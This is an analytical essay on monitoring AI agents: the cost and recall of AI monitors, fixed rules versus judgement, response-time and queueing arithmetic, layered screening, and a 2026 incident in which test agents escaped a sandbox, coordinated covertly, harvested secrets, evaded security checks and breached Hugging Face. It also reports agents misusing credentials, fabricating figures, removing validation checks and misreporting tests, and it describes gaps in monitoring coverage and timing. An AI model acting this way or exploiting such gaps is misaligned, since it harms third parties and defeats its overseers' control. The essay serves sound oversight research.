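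Whether AI monitors detect bad sessions well enough depends on what they replace. A monitor with a recall of 40% finds forty times as many bad sessions as people would by reading a random 1% sample, so on present evidence AI monitors find far more than people could by reading sessions themselves. It is much harder to show that a company can rely on a monitor to find nearly every bad session. OpenAI's monitor has still been useful. One alert led the company to rewrite instructions that had encouraged an agent to work around an access restriction, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them.

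### What it costs to monitor everything

Developers usually state the cost of a monitor as a percentage of inference cost, the cost of running a trained model. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, could raise inference costs by over 20%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Anthropic later cut the overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged.

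That result doesn't transfer directly to agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's system also screens in stages, starting with light activation probes and passing anything worrying to automated investigators that use more compute. So screening in stages doesn't by itself reduce monitoring to 1% of the compute being monitored.

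How much compute a company saves depends on how often the light check triggers a full investigation. If the light check uses 0.5% as much compute as the agent and a full investigation uses 30% as much, investigating 2% of the activity brings the total overhead to 1.1%, and investigating 65% brings it to 20%. OpenAI's investigators examine tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. This takes more work than checking an answer for forbidden content, which probably explains some of the difference in compute.

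Monitoring that adds 20% to the cost of running agents is still cheaper than human reading. The median member of OpenAI's research organisation uses more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. Adding 20% would cost about $120, which would pay for few of the five hours of skilled reading that the same agents might need. A business that resells agents' work at a thin margin might not monitor them at all if doing so added 20% to its costs. Apollo says its product adds 3–5% to the cost of the agent, or 1–3% in a lighter, slightly less accurate version.

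The total cost of monitoring at OpenAI is harder to judge because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes, the company didn't say what share of its compute it now monitors. A spokesperson told The Register that the cost relates to internal research and won't be passed on to customers.

These percentages leave out other costs. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive to be practical. Even if the bank were willing to pay, the records are held by several companies that don't share them. An AI monitor, even one that is cheap to run, can't examine records that weren't kept. The bank also needs someone to review the alerts who can tell a defensible decision from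 a discriminatory one.

Cost also affects what a company includes when it says it monitors "everything". In March, OpenAI's monitoring covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In August, OpenAI said its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered all training and inference in which models used tools. The two statements are compatible because the March figure applied only to internal coding agents.

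OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra, monitoring covers all inference with tools. Monitoring takes 20% of the compute, so each extension is expensive, and a company under pressure will be tempted to leave out whatever it considers low-risk.

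### The case for logs, fixed rules and tight permissions

The first two premises imply that software has to do most of the detecting, but the software needn't be an AI model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, has long distrusted using one AI model to guard another. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) argued against this as a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. He wrote that in security "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good", because attackers will search for the other 1%.

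He compared the attack with SQL injection, an older one in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers have a remedy that is certain to work if they apply it correctly, and when an attack gets through, they know what to fix. Nobody can be certain that a second AI model will stop an attack, because it may obey the same malicious text as the first. He also expected false alarms. A filter for injection attacks might block the translation of an article about them. He accepted that a defence that works 95% of the time is good enough for some applications.

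The essay is about prompt injection, and only part of it applies to monitoring agents. A monitor with 83% recall on overeager actions is useful because an overeager agent isn't looking for gaps in it. If an outsider has planted instructions in a web page, or the agent is hiding what it does, the outsider or the agent is looking for those gaps, and recall measured on ordinary mistakes will overstate how much the monitor catches.

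The Hugging Face attack gave Willison (2026) a more direct example. On his weblog that July, he wondered how OpenAI had failed to notice that an agent had broken out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, since he assumed the company would be watching network traffic closely. He accepted that the mistake was easier to imagine because such companies run so many tests at once. Inc. Russia reports that he prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors, and that he considers the network monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic too lax. He also worries that a harmful model could suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. Avery Pennarun, who heads the networking company Tailscale, sees nothing fundamentally new in the problem and thinks companies should control agents on the same principles as they control ordinary users' access to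 a network.

Tight permissions can make some detection unnecessary. Willison (2026) praises Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, because a user can specify which files and folders a program may read or write and which network hosts it may contact. An agent confined to its project folder in this way could not have opened the credentials file in the developer's home directory, whatever its reasons. A company can also apply a rule to the whole set-up before an agent starts work, without having to judge what the agent is doing. In 2025, for example, Willison warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an attacker can use the combination to steal the data.

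Fixed rules can also be used to monitor the agent's actions. The security group SANS Internet Storm Center describes numbat, a detector that attaches to coding agents and compares their actions with a catalogue of rules, in categories that include secrets, privilege, exfiltration (sending data out) and reconnaissance. One rule checks whether an agent is scanning a network to see which machines are on it. Rules like this need very little computing and give the same result for the same action every time, even if the agent has written a persuasive explanation.

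Srikumar and Nguyen answer that constraints depend on a company predicting how its agents will fail, and that monitoring exists for the failures it can't predict. This is only partly right, because a rule that an agent must not contact any address outside an approved list works against escape methods nobody has thought of. The rule restricts where traffic goes, however the agent sends it. The company still has to predict which boundaries matter, but that is easier than predicting every way of crossing them.

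Their answer does hold for harm inside the boundaries. AAIF's *agent observability what to track first*, a guide to logging agents, points out that a run can finish without reporting an error even though the agent called the wrong tool, used outdated information or repeated itself for ten minutes. No rule about files and addresses would flag such a run. Fixed rules also produce false alerts, as the mail-server login rule in Tsegai and colleagues' sample did.

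The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack give the best evidence that logs alone aren't enough. One of them, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said there was so much data that it was physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI, according to Inc. Russia. He and Willison were talking about different tasks, though. A rule that flagged any unexpected connection from the sandbox to the internet might have revealed the breach in a single line, but the investigators had to find out what a large group of agents was trying to do, which such a rule couldn't have explained.

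The table divides some common questions about agents' work in the same way.

| Question | Better suited | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent contact an address that isn't on the approved list? | Fixed rule | The list settles it |
| Did it open or change a file outside the project? | Fixed rule | The file's location settles it |
| Did a password in a known format leave the machine? | Fixed rule | A text pattern finds it, unless something has disguised the password |
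| Did the user's request cover this action? | Judgement | The answer depends on what the user meant |
| Did the agent do the work it reports? | Judgement | The run can finish without an error either way |
| Do several harmless-looking sessions add up to an attack? | Judgement | No single action need break a rule |

A company can use both methods on the same session. In the credentials case, a fixed rule can flag each time an agent opens the file, at almost no cost. An AI monitor can then check the few flagged sessions against the developer's request and the project's instructions. OpenAI's August changes similarly combined approaches. The company isolated its riskier work from the internet, so that one breach shouldn't be enough to get out, and extended its AI monitoring. Rules can't flag a session that breaks none of them, so a company that wants to find an agent misusing its permitted access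 still has to pay for an AI monitor to examine those sessions too.

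## The argument from speed: acting before the harm is done

An AI monitor could examine every session overnight and leave its alerts for the morning. Real-time monitoring is worth paying for only if agents can do serious damage before then and a person or program acts on the alerts in time. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that agents can do such damage, but it gives much less reason for confidence that anyone will act on the alerts in time.

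### The time condition

Monitoring can prevent a particular harm only if

time to detect + time to triage + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Both sides start when the first evidence of the problem appears in the log. Time to triage includes any time the alert waits in a queue. Time to stop includes any work left after a responder decides to end a session, such as finding out which machines it is using and cancelling the passwords it has collected.

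In the credentials example, suppose the agent would use the production key 20 minutes after reading it. The monitor raises an alert after 1 minute, and the reviewer opens it 5 minutes later, takes 8 minutes to decide and needs 2 more to replace the key. The whole process takes 16 minutes, so the key is replaced before the agent can use it. If the reviewer is in a meeting and opens the alert after half an hour, the replacement comes too late even if the monitor raised the alert instantly.

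Queues can be long even when reviewers keep up with the work on average. Suppose one reviewer gets through six alerts an hour. For alerts that arrive at random and vary in how long they take, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait in hours:

average wait = (alerts per hour ÷ reviews per hour) ÷ (reviews per hour − alerts per hour)

With three alerts an hour, the wait is 10 minutes. With five, it is 50 minutes, and with 5.7, it is more than three hours. If alerts arrive faster than six an hour, the wait keeps growing.

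At 5.7 alerts an hour, the response takes more than three hours, and replacing a monitor that takes 15 minutes with one that takes 1 minute would save 14 minutes of that. Removing enough false alerts to cut the rate to three an hour would save about three hours. Better precision can therefore shorten a busy reviewer's response far more than a faster monitor does.

Companies can keep the worst alerts out of the queue by paging, which means notifying an on-call person who must respond at once. This works only while pages are rare, because frequent pages can form a queue too.

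### Signals and responses at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates of the warning signs and of what staff did about them.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continues through June |
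| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning of the internal network | Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brings down a shared software server, and an alert follows | Responders find that agents had taken control of the server, then rebuild it and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Agents reach the internet again, hours after the tests resume | None |
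| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flags unusual use of credentials | Responders begin stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |

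OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's AI monitors did not run on the evaluations involved. The alerts in June and July came from conventional security tools and from a server that had stopped working.

OpenAI had the alert of 27 June two weeks before the breach. The people who investigated it worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, and then decided to let the run continue. A faster monitor would have brought them to the same decision sooner, so the lack of a good enough monitor doesn't fully explain the breach.

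Their decision may have seemed reasonable at the time, since an agent that scans a network during a hacking test can appear to be doing its job. Information was also poorly shared. A team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had seen it in June, yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize its significance. They treated the outage as a security problem on one server, fixed the server and let the tests resume.

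Stopping AI agents can take hours even when staff respond to an alert. After the alert of 19 July, five and a half hours passed before responders began to end the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

The account of the early signals comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent review leaves out the decisions in May and June. But OpenAI has little reason to invent missed warnings, and the journalists Metz and Stone report that the company conceded that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

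The timeline supports the claim that agents can do serious damage overnight. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several clusters. A monitor that reported the next morning would have been too late to stop most of that.

### Knight Capital's warning emails

The American broker Knight Capital had ignored its own warnings in much the same way 14 years earlier. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes 97 automatic emails that reached staff before the market opened and mentioned an error in the trading system. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Within about 45 minutes of the opening, the firm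 had built up positions that cost it more than $460 million.

The first emails arrived about an hour and a half before trading began, which gave Knight twice as long to act as the software later took to do the damage. Nobody had the job of reading the emails, so triage never started.

After the market opened, Knight's staff knew that something was wrong but did not know the cause. They removed the new software from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. A control that stopped trading once the firm's positions passed a fixed limit would not have needed a diagnosis. This strongly supports automatic halts when damage builds up within minutes. But Knight's case is easier than most cases involving agents, because a trading firm can state in advance how large a position is too large.

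### OpenAI's replay of the incident

OpenAI later ran the recorded activity from July through its current monitors and said in August that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the more detailed figures that OpenAI published in October. The monitors would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

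With thirty hours, responders would have had a day to spare even if they had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, as they did on 19 July.

However, the replay is weak evidence that OpenAI would have prevented the breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that the company ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also knew what to look for. When it reviewed old training and evaluation logs after the attack, it used hindsight to improve its monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitors in the replay had already been improved in this way, we can infer little from their success about how they would handle an incident that nobody has studied yet.

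A replay of one incident also can't measure false alarms. A useless monitor that flagged every session would have passed this test. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how many other alerts the same monitors would have raised across OpenAI's work that week, since responders would have had to find this alert among them.

The lead time also depends on the choice of start and end points. In OpenAI's chronology, agents were on the open internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the first secrets leaked from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. Either "more than 30 hours" is a considerable understatement, or the replay's count starts from a later escape, such as one on the night of 9 July. In the second case, agents had already been online for well over a day when the count began.

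The recorded agents also could not react to the new monitor. Live agents might have behaved differently with it running, because Metz and Stone report that METR and Redwood found the agents tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies.

The most serious limitation is that the replay stops at the alert, so it tests only the first term of the time condition. In June the other terms were the problem, because staff received a genuine alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. A replay can't show whether the people on call in July would have done any better.

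### The live case in September

In September 2026, a model reached the internet during a training run from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment, according to Diario TI.

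This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew the answer in advance and a real person had to respond. OpenAI had also begun isolating risky work more strictly after the July attack, so the monitors caught something the new barriers had let through. The three-minute wait is particularly encouraging because it suggests that serious alerts were not waiting in a long queue.

But this is one case, and OpenAI chose to publicise it. An escape that the monitors missed could not have been reported as a success. The behaviour also closely resembled the July incident, so it was the kind that OpenAI had most reason to prepare for. The 18 minutes cover detection and the wait for a reviewer, but not the time needed to decide what to do and stop the behaviour.

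Whether 18 minutes is fast enough depends on how early the evidence appears. In July, the agents took days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's secrets, so responders would have had plenty of time if a monitor had caught the escape itself. They would have had almost none if it had noticed nothing until the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's chronology shows that Hugging Face's server returned the first secrets three minutes after the upload of the file that exposed them. Detecting a preliminary step early is therefore much more useful than detecting the harmful step quickly.

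### Behaviour discovered months later

Other cases came to light much more slowly. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company said it had observed in the previous six months. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* dates the earliest case to October 2025. If OpenAI first observed it within those six months, the behaviour went undiscovered for at least four and a half months.

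The true delay in that case was probably longer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes the October case as a test of whether a model could cite public information. The model uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists what looks like the same case, involving a question about large lakes, with a discovery date of 25 May 2026. If they are the same case, nobody noticed for about seven months.

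At least three of the six cases share that discovery date, so they look more like the results of a search through old logs than alerts that arrived one by one. Such a search can still help OpenAI train a habit out of its models.

OpenAI can't always undo what happened in the session, though. In another case discovered on 25 May, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. Anyone who had relied on those figures would have needed a warning within hours.

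According to NDTV, OpenAI cautions that the six reports are not a complete list and don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs, so they can't establish a typical delay. They do show that a company can detect such behaviour quickly in one part of its work and very slowly in another.

### Before, during or after the action

A company can check an action before it happens, pause a session that looks suspicious, or review the session after it ends. Later checks have more evidence but can prevent less harm.

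| | Block before the action | Pause during the session | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the agent | A little on every checked action | None until an alert, then as long as the pause lasts | None |
| Main cost | Checking every action, and refusing some harmless ones | Idle agents, interrupted work and staff time to release them | Staff time, and repairs to whatever went wrong |
| Irreversible harm | Prevents it, if the check recognises the action | Prevents only what would have come after the pause | Helps only to prevent a repeat |

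Blocking automatically satisfies the time condition because the action waits for the verdict, but it delays everything the company checks. In a session with 200 checked actions, a monitor that takes two seconds per action delays the agent by about seven minutes, while a person who takes two minutes per action delays it by nearly seven hours.

A check on a single action can also miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary steps. A monitor that follows the whole session is more likely to detect the plan, but by then the agent may have carried out part of it. Someone who reads the log after the session ends has the most evidence but can no longer stop any of the agent's actions.

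OpenAI's Codex auto-review is a check of the first kind, since it examines commands that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tried it on recorded sessions from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. This test has some of the same weaknesses as the replay, but the benefit of a correct verdict is clearer. The feature blocks the action or asks a user to confirm it, so preventing harm doesn't depend on a responder acting faster than the agent.

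Partnership on AI gives examples for each of its three criteria for real-time detection:

- **Stakes:** High-stakes examples include access to sensitive personal or financial data, work that affects people's health, and changes to critical code. Scheduling and summarising are low-stakes.
- **Reversibility:** Payments, deleted records and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a sandbox or test environment counts as reversible.
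- **Affordances**, or what the agent's design lets it do: An agent that chooses and combines its own tools and remembers things between sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow.

These criteria help a company choose among the three kinds of check. A payment is high-stakes and irreversible, so the company should check it beforehand. If an agent is reorganising files that have a backup, pausing it during the task will usually be soon enough. A poor summary can wait for a weekly review. Partnership on AI recommends layering checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is well above OpenAI's later estimate of 20%.

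The Hugging Face incident shows a problem with judging in advance whether an agent's actions can be reversed. The agents were working in a sandboxed test environment, which Partnership on AI gives as an example of a reversible setting, but it was reversible only while the sandbox contained them. A company should therefore ask what an agent could do if its containment failed, and monitor attempts to leave the sandbox more strictly than the work inside it.

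Speed is a separate consideration that the criteria don't mention. The stakes may be the same whether an agent corrupts a database slowly or deletes it in a second, but a reviewer has time to respond only in the first case.

### When an automatic pause pays

If people are too slow to act before harm is done, software can pause a session as soon as the monitor raises an alert. Most alerts may be false, so the company has to decide whether preventing harm this way is worth the interruptions.

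Let p be the chance that an alert is correct. H is the harm that a pause averts when the alert is correct, and C is the cost of a needless pause when it is false. An automatic pause pays when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by p × C gives a more convenient form:

H ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p

The right-hand side is the number of false alerts for each correct one. At the invented company's lowest threshold, which gives 98 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, it is about 102. If a needless pause costs $5 in lost time, the average correct alert has to avert more than about $510 of harm for the pauses to be worthwhile. Misuse of a production key could easily cost more than that, but a clumsy edit to a file with a saved earlier version would not. With one false alert for each correct one, the average correct alert would only have to avert more than $5 of harm.

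An automatic pause can make sense even when about 99% of alerts are false, if pauses cause little disruption and the harm they could prevent is large. The company should assess this separately for each kind of alert, because a single average across stolen keys and spelling mistakes would lead to too many pauses for trivial matters and perhaps too few for serious ones.

H is the additional harm that the automatic pause prevents, so counting all the damage an agent might do overestimates it. Suppose an agent would do $10,000 of damage, spread evenly over ten hours, and a reviewer would stop it after one hour anyway. Pausing it immediately prevents at most $1,000 of damage.

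A needless pause can also do more harm than it first appears. Someone has to release the session, so a pause lasts at least as long as the wait for review. If the software paused all 10,097 flagged sessions and staff could review only 600 a day, most of the paused agents would never resume, and a $5 delay would become a lost task. A company that pauses this many sessions needs a way to release harmless ones without waiting for staff, such as a second automated check. Some work is also dangerous to interrupt. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave both databases wrong.

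The scope of the pause matters even more. Stopping one session may cost a few dollars, but OpenAI halted far more after the July attack. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. A 1% chance that an alert is correct might justify stopping one session, but stopping a company's training programme would require much stronger evidence.

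### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has adopted a compromise between waiting for a person and pausing automatically. Its most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they must pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it.

Under the pause rule, the half hour gives reviewers time to clear the obvious false alerts, so the company pauses activity only when an alert is correct or hard to dismiss. However, when an alert is correct, the activity can continue for up to 30 more minutes.

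The rule OpenAI announced in August 2026 is an instruction to staff that software does not enforce. At that time, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations if the people it paged did not respond within a short period, and it described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an "end goal". It is unclear whether the company has since introduced an automatic halt. Without one, the rule depends on somebody answering the page and being willing to stop expensive work.

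Whether a run is paused also depends on how staff classify the alert. The responders on 27 June recognised that the activity was real but judged that it did not require a halt. The new rule would have required them to pause the run only if OpenAI had rated the alert as severe and they had not called it a "false positive" because they considered the activity harmless. OpenAI says it is writing clearer triggers for such cases, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

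Even if everyone follows the rule, it is too slow to prevent some kinds of harm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem, and staff may then take another 30 minutes to decide. An hour would have been quick enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach if the monitors had caught the escape, but Knight Capital's losses would already have been complete by then. Where an agent can move money or delete records, a company needs to block the dangerous action beforehand or let software pause the session at once, and have a person review the decision afterwards.

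## Screening in layers before a person is called

Staff can settle an alert within 30 minutes only if few alerts reach them. At its lowest threshold, the invented company's monitor catches 98 of the day's 100 bad sessions but also raises 9,999 false alerts. A threshold high enough to remove nearly all the false alerts misses half the bad sessions. Layered screening is a way around this trade-off. A first check that uses little compute examines every session at a low threshold, a second check that uses more compute examines only the sessions the first one flagged, and people review those that the second check also flags.

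Several developers have arrived at this design. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, describes papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which activation probes screen first and a language model examines what they flag. Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and reads both the user's message and the model's reply. DeepMind's screens for help with cyberattacks and reads only the user's side. Every method DeepMind tried still missed known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, more than 1% of the time. Both systems look for people misusing a model, while OpenAI uses the same design to look for misbehaviour by its own agents.

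### A million sessions through three layers

Suppose the invented company puts three layers in front of its reviewers. The first flags 99% of bad sessions and 5% of harmless ones. The second flags 95% of the bad sessions that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones. The third flags 95% of the bad sessions that reach it and 5% of the harmless ones. Checking one session costs 1 unit in the first layer, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third.

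| Layer | Sessions checked | Bad sessions passed on | Harmless sessions passed on | Bad sessions lost | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 99 | 49,995 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Second | 50,094 | 94 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,009,400 |
| Third | 1,094 | 89 | 50 | 5 | 1,094,000 |

About 139 sessions a day reach a person, and 89 of them are bad, so precision is about 64%, compared with about 1% for the single monitor. At ten minutes each, the 139 sessions take 23 hours to review, which is a day's work for three people instead of 210.

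The gain comes from multiplying the false-alarm rates. No layer has a rate below 2%, but 5% of 2% of 5% is 0.005%, or 1 harmless session in 20,000. The recalls multiply too, and 99% of 95% of 95% is about 89%. The company misses about 11 bad sessions a day, because no later layer can recover a session that an earlier one has closed. If the first layer's recall were 80%, only 72 bad sessions a day would reach people, so it makes sense to tune the first layer for recall and use the later ones to remove its false alarms.

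The three layers together cost about 7.1 million units, or about 7% of the 100 million it would cost to run the second layer on every session. Most of the money still goes on the second layer, and nearly everything that layer examines is a false alarm from the first. False alarms can therefore be the largest expense even if no person ever sees them. Halving the first layer's false-alarm rate would cut the total to about 4.1 million units.

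The company has to measure the second and third layers' rates on the sessions that reach them, because each layer may well flag the same harmless sessions that the previous layer flagged by mistake.

### The first checks in OpenAI's system

OpenAI's current system, which it described on 29 October 2026, begins with activation probes tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. According to NDTV Profit, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of the coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to the next check because of the probes' "sensitivity", which could mean that they flag too much of this traffic or too little.

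The random 5% of unflagged activity that OpenAI sends on anyway has a specific purpose. Diario TI explains that the company is still working out whether the probes can detect kinds of misalignment that nobody has seen before. (Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, such as deceiving a user or acting without permission.)

Such a sample looks very inefficient in the invented company. It would send about 47,500 extra sessions a day to the second layer and raise the total cost by about 80%. If the later layers kept the same false-alarm rates, it would also add 47 false alerts a day to the reviewers' queue. The first layer misses only one bad session a day, so the sample would include one about every 20 days.

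But the 99% recall behind that calculation applies to behaviour the company has already tested. Suppose agents begin misbehaving in a new way in 200 sessions a day, and the probes detect none of it. The only ones to reach the second layer would be the ten or so a day picked by the sample. About nine of those would reach a person if the later layers detect the new behaviour as well as they do the old, and the company would know within a day or two that its first layer was missing something. A smaller sample would cost less but take longer to reveal the problem. At 0.5%, about one such session a day would reach a person.

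The next check is an AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning trace and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, and it has the same context the agent had when it acted.

For traffic that skips the probes, this model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once). An agent can work for a long time within one turn, which can delay the check. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

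The choice of monitoring model seems to matter. Diario TI reports that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those running on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI concedes that part of the advantage comes from having written the monitoring instructions for Sol. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but it has not published numerical detection rates, so outsiders cannot replace the invented rates in the table with real ones.

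### Investigating agents, logs and responders

If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent examines it. The investigator can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read transcripts from before the monitored agent's latest summary, and reconstruct the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. This helps it dismiss flags that are accurate but concern harmless activity, such as loading a password that the project's tests need.

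OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may require someone to step in, such as an agent reading a production key or gaining access to a system without authorisation. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. They would usually handle a case where an agent claims to have run a test it skipped.

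The split lets the company set two thresholds. A false alarm from a security investigator may wake somebody at night. One from an alignment investigator adds a bad example to a collection that researchers will read later, so alignment investigators can flag much weaker evidence. The main risk is misclassifying a case. If an agent's false report conceals ongoing damage and the case is treated as research material, nobody stops the damage.

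NDTV Profit describes a further stage for sensitive work that compares the agent's conversation with network logs, other system records and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. AI reviewers on the alignment side compare reports across cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. In workloads without this stage, the security investigator from the previous stage can alert people directly.

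Checking the logs adds evidence that another reading of the transcript can't provide. If an agent's conversation contains nothing about contacting an outside server but the network log shows a connection, the discrepancy is itself evidence. Logs can also rule out a suspected upload. A transcript may contain a command to upload a file, while the network log shows that the connection failed and nothing left the machine. The attempt may still deserve study, but nobody needs to be called immediately.

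People handle the last stage. When paging is switched on, high-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. The responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts can also automatically pause the affected work during the investigation. According to Diario TI, in October OpenAI was still developing a broader safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

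### What still gets in the way

Because of false alarms, OpenAI still keeps paging on around the clock for only some of its workloads. That is discouraging given how much screening comes first, but the invented figures suggest a reason. A team working through alerts by day could manage the 139 that survive three layers. As pages, they would arrive every ten minutes, day and night. Paging only for the most severe tenth would still mean a call every hour and three quarters. Better precision would help only to a limited extent, because 89 of the 139 alerts are genuine.

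A workload can therefore have excellent automated monitoring but nobody awake to act on its alerts. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most work by models that the company rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. Monitoring coverage doesn't show how soon a person responds, so a company that reports it ought to report its paging coverage too.

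OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, treats monitoring as one defence alongside alignment of the models themselves, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain models during research, and on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. Other defences are certainly necessary if real monitors miss anything like the share of bad sessions assumed in the invented example. In that example, eleven missed sessions a day add up to about 4,000 a year, and the company has only its sandboxes, permissions and blocks to protect it in those sessions.

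In a post of 3 December on measuring alignment, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. A failure that occurs in 1 session in 10 million would need about 30 million sessions for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The invented company runs that many in a month, but a smaller one might replace the model before the failure appeared. OpenAI also points out that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn. If software stops an agent's first improper step, reviewers can't tell from the record how far the agent would have gone.

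OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to provoke rare failures, rather than only waiting for them to occur. The agents change a model's task and surroundings, watch what it does and adapt the next attempt. In these audits, models have used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. The company can then test whether its safeguards would detect and contain the same behaviour.

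Like planted sessions, provoked failures can help measure recall, but the post doesn't report what share of them the monitors caught. A failure that an auditor worked hard to produce may also look different from one that arises by accident in ordinary work, so recall measured this way could be higher or lower than recall on real sessions.

### Letting AI close security alerts

Each layer closes some alerts and passes others on. The closures are harder to check because a closed alert may never get another look. The best evidence on them comes from corporate security teams, whose first stage of triage either closes an alert or sends it to an analyst for deeper investigation.

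Tsegai and colleagues tested this stage by replaying four days of recorded computer and network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through working security software. Each AI system started from a single alert and had to choose which logs to search before deciding. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to the attack.

Five common ways of organising an AI agent's work missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. In one, the agent answered after a few searches. In another, it used each result to choose the next search. In a third, it ran several investigations and took a majority vote, and in the remaining two it reviewed its own conclusions before deciding.

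Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. One of the two reviewing approaches corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while the other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Both tended to reinterpret evidence they already had instead of looking for more. An extra layer that only rereads the same transcript could easily have the same problem. OpenAI's later layers at least have access to new evidence.

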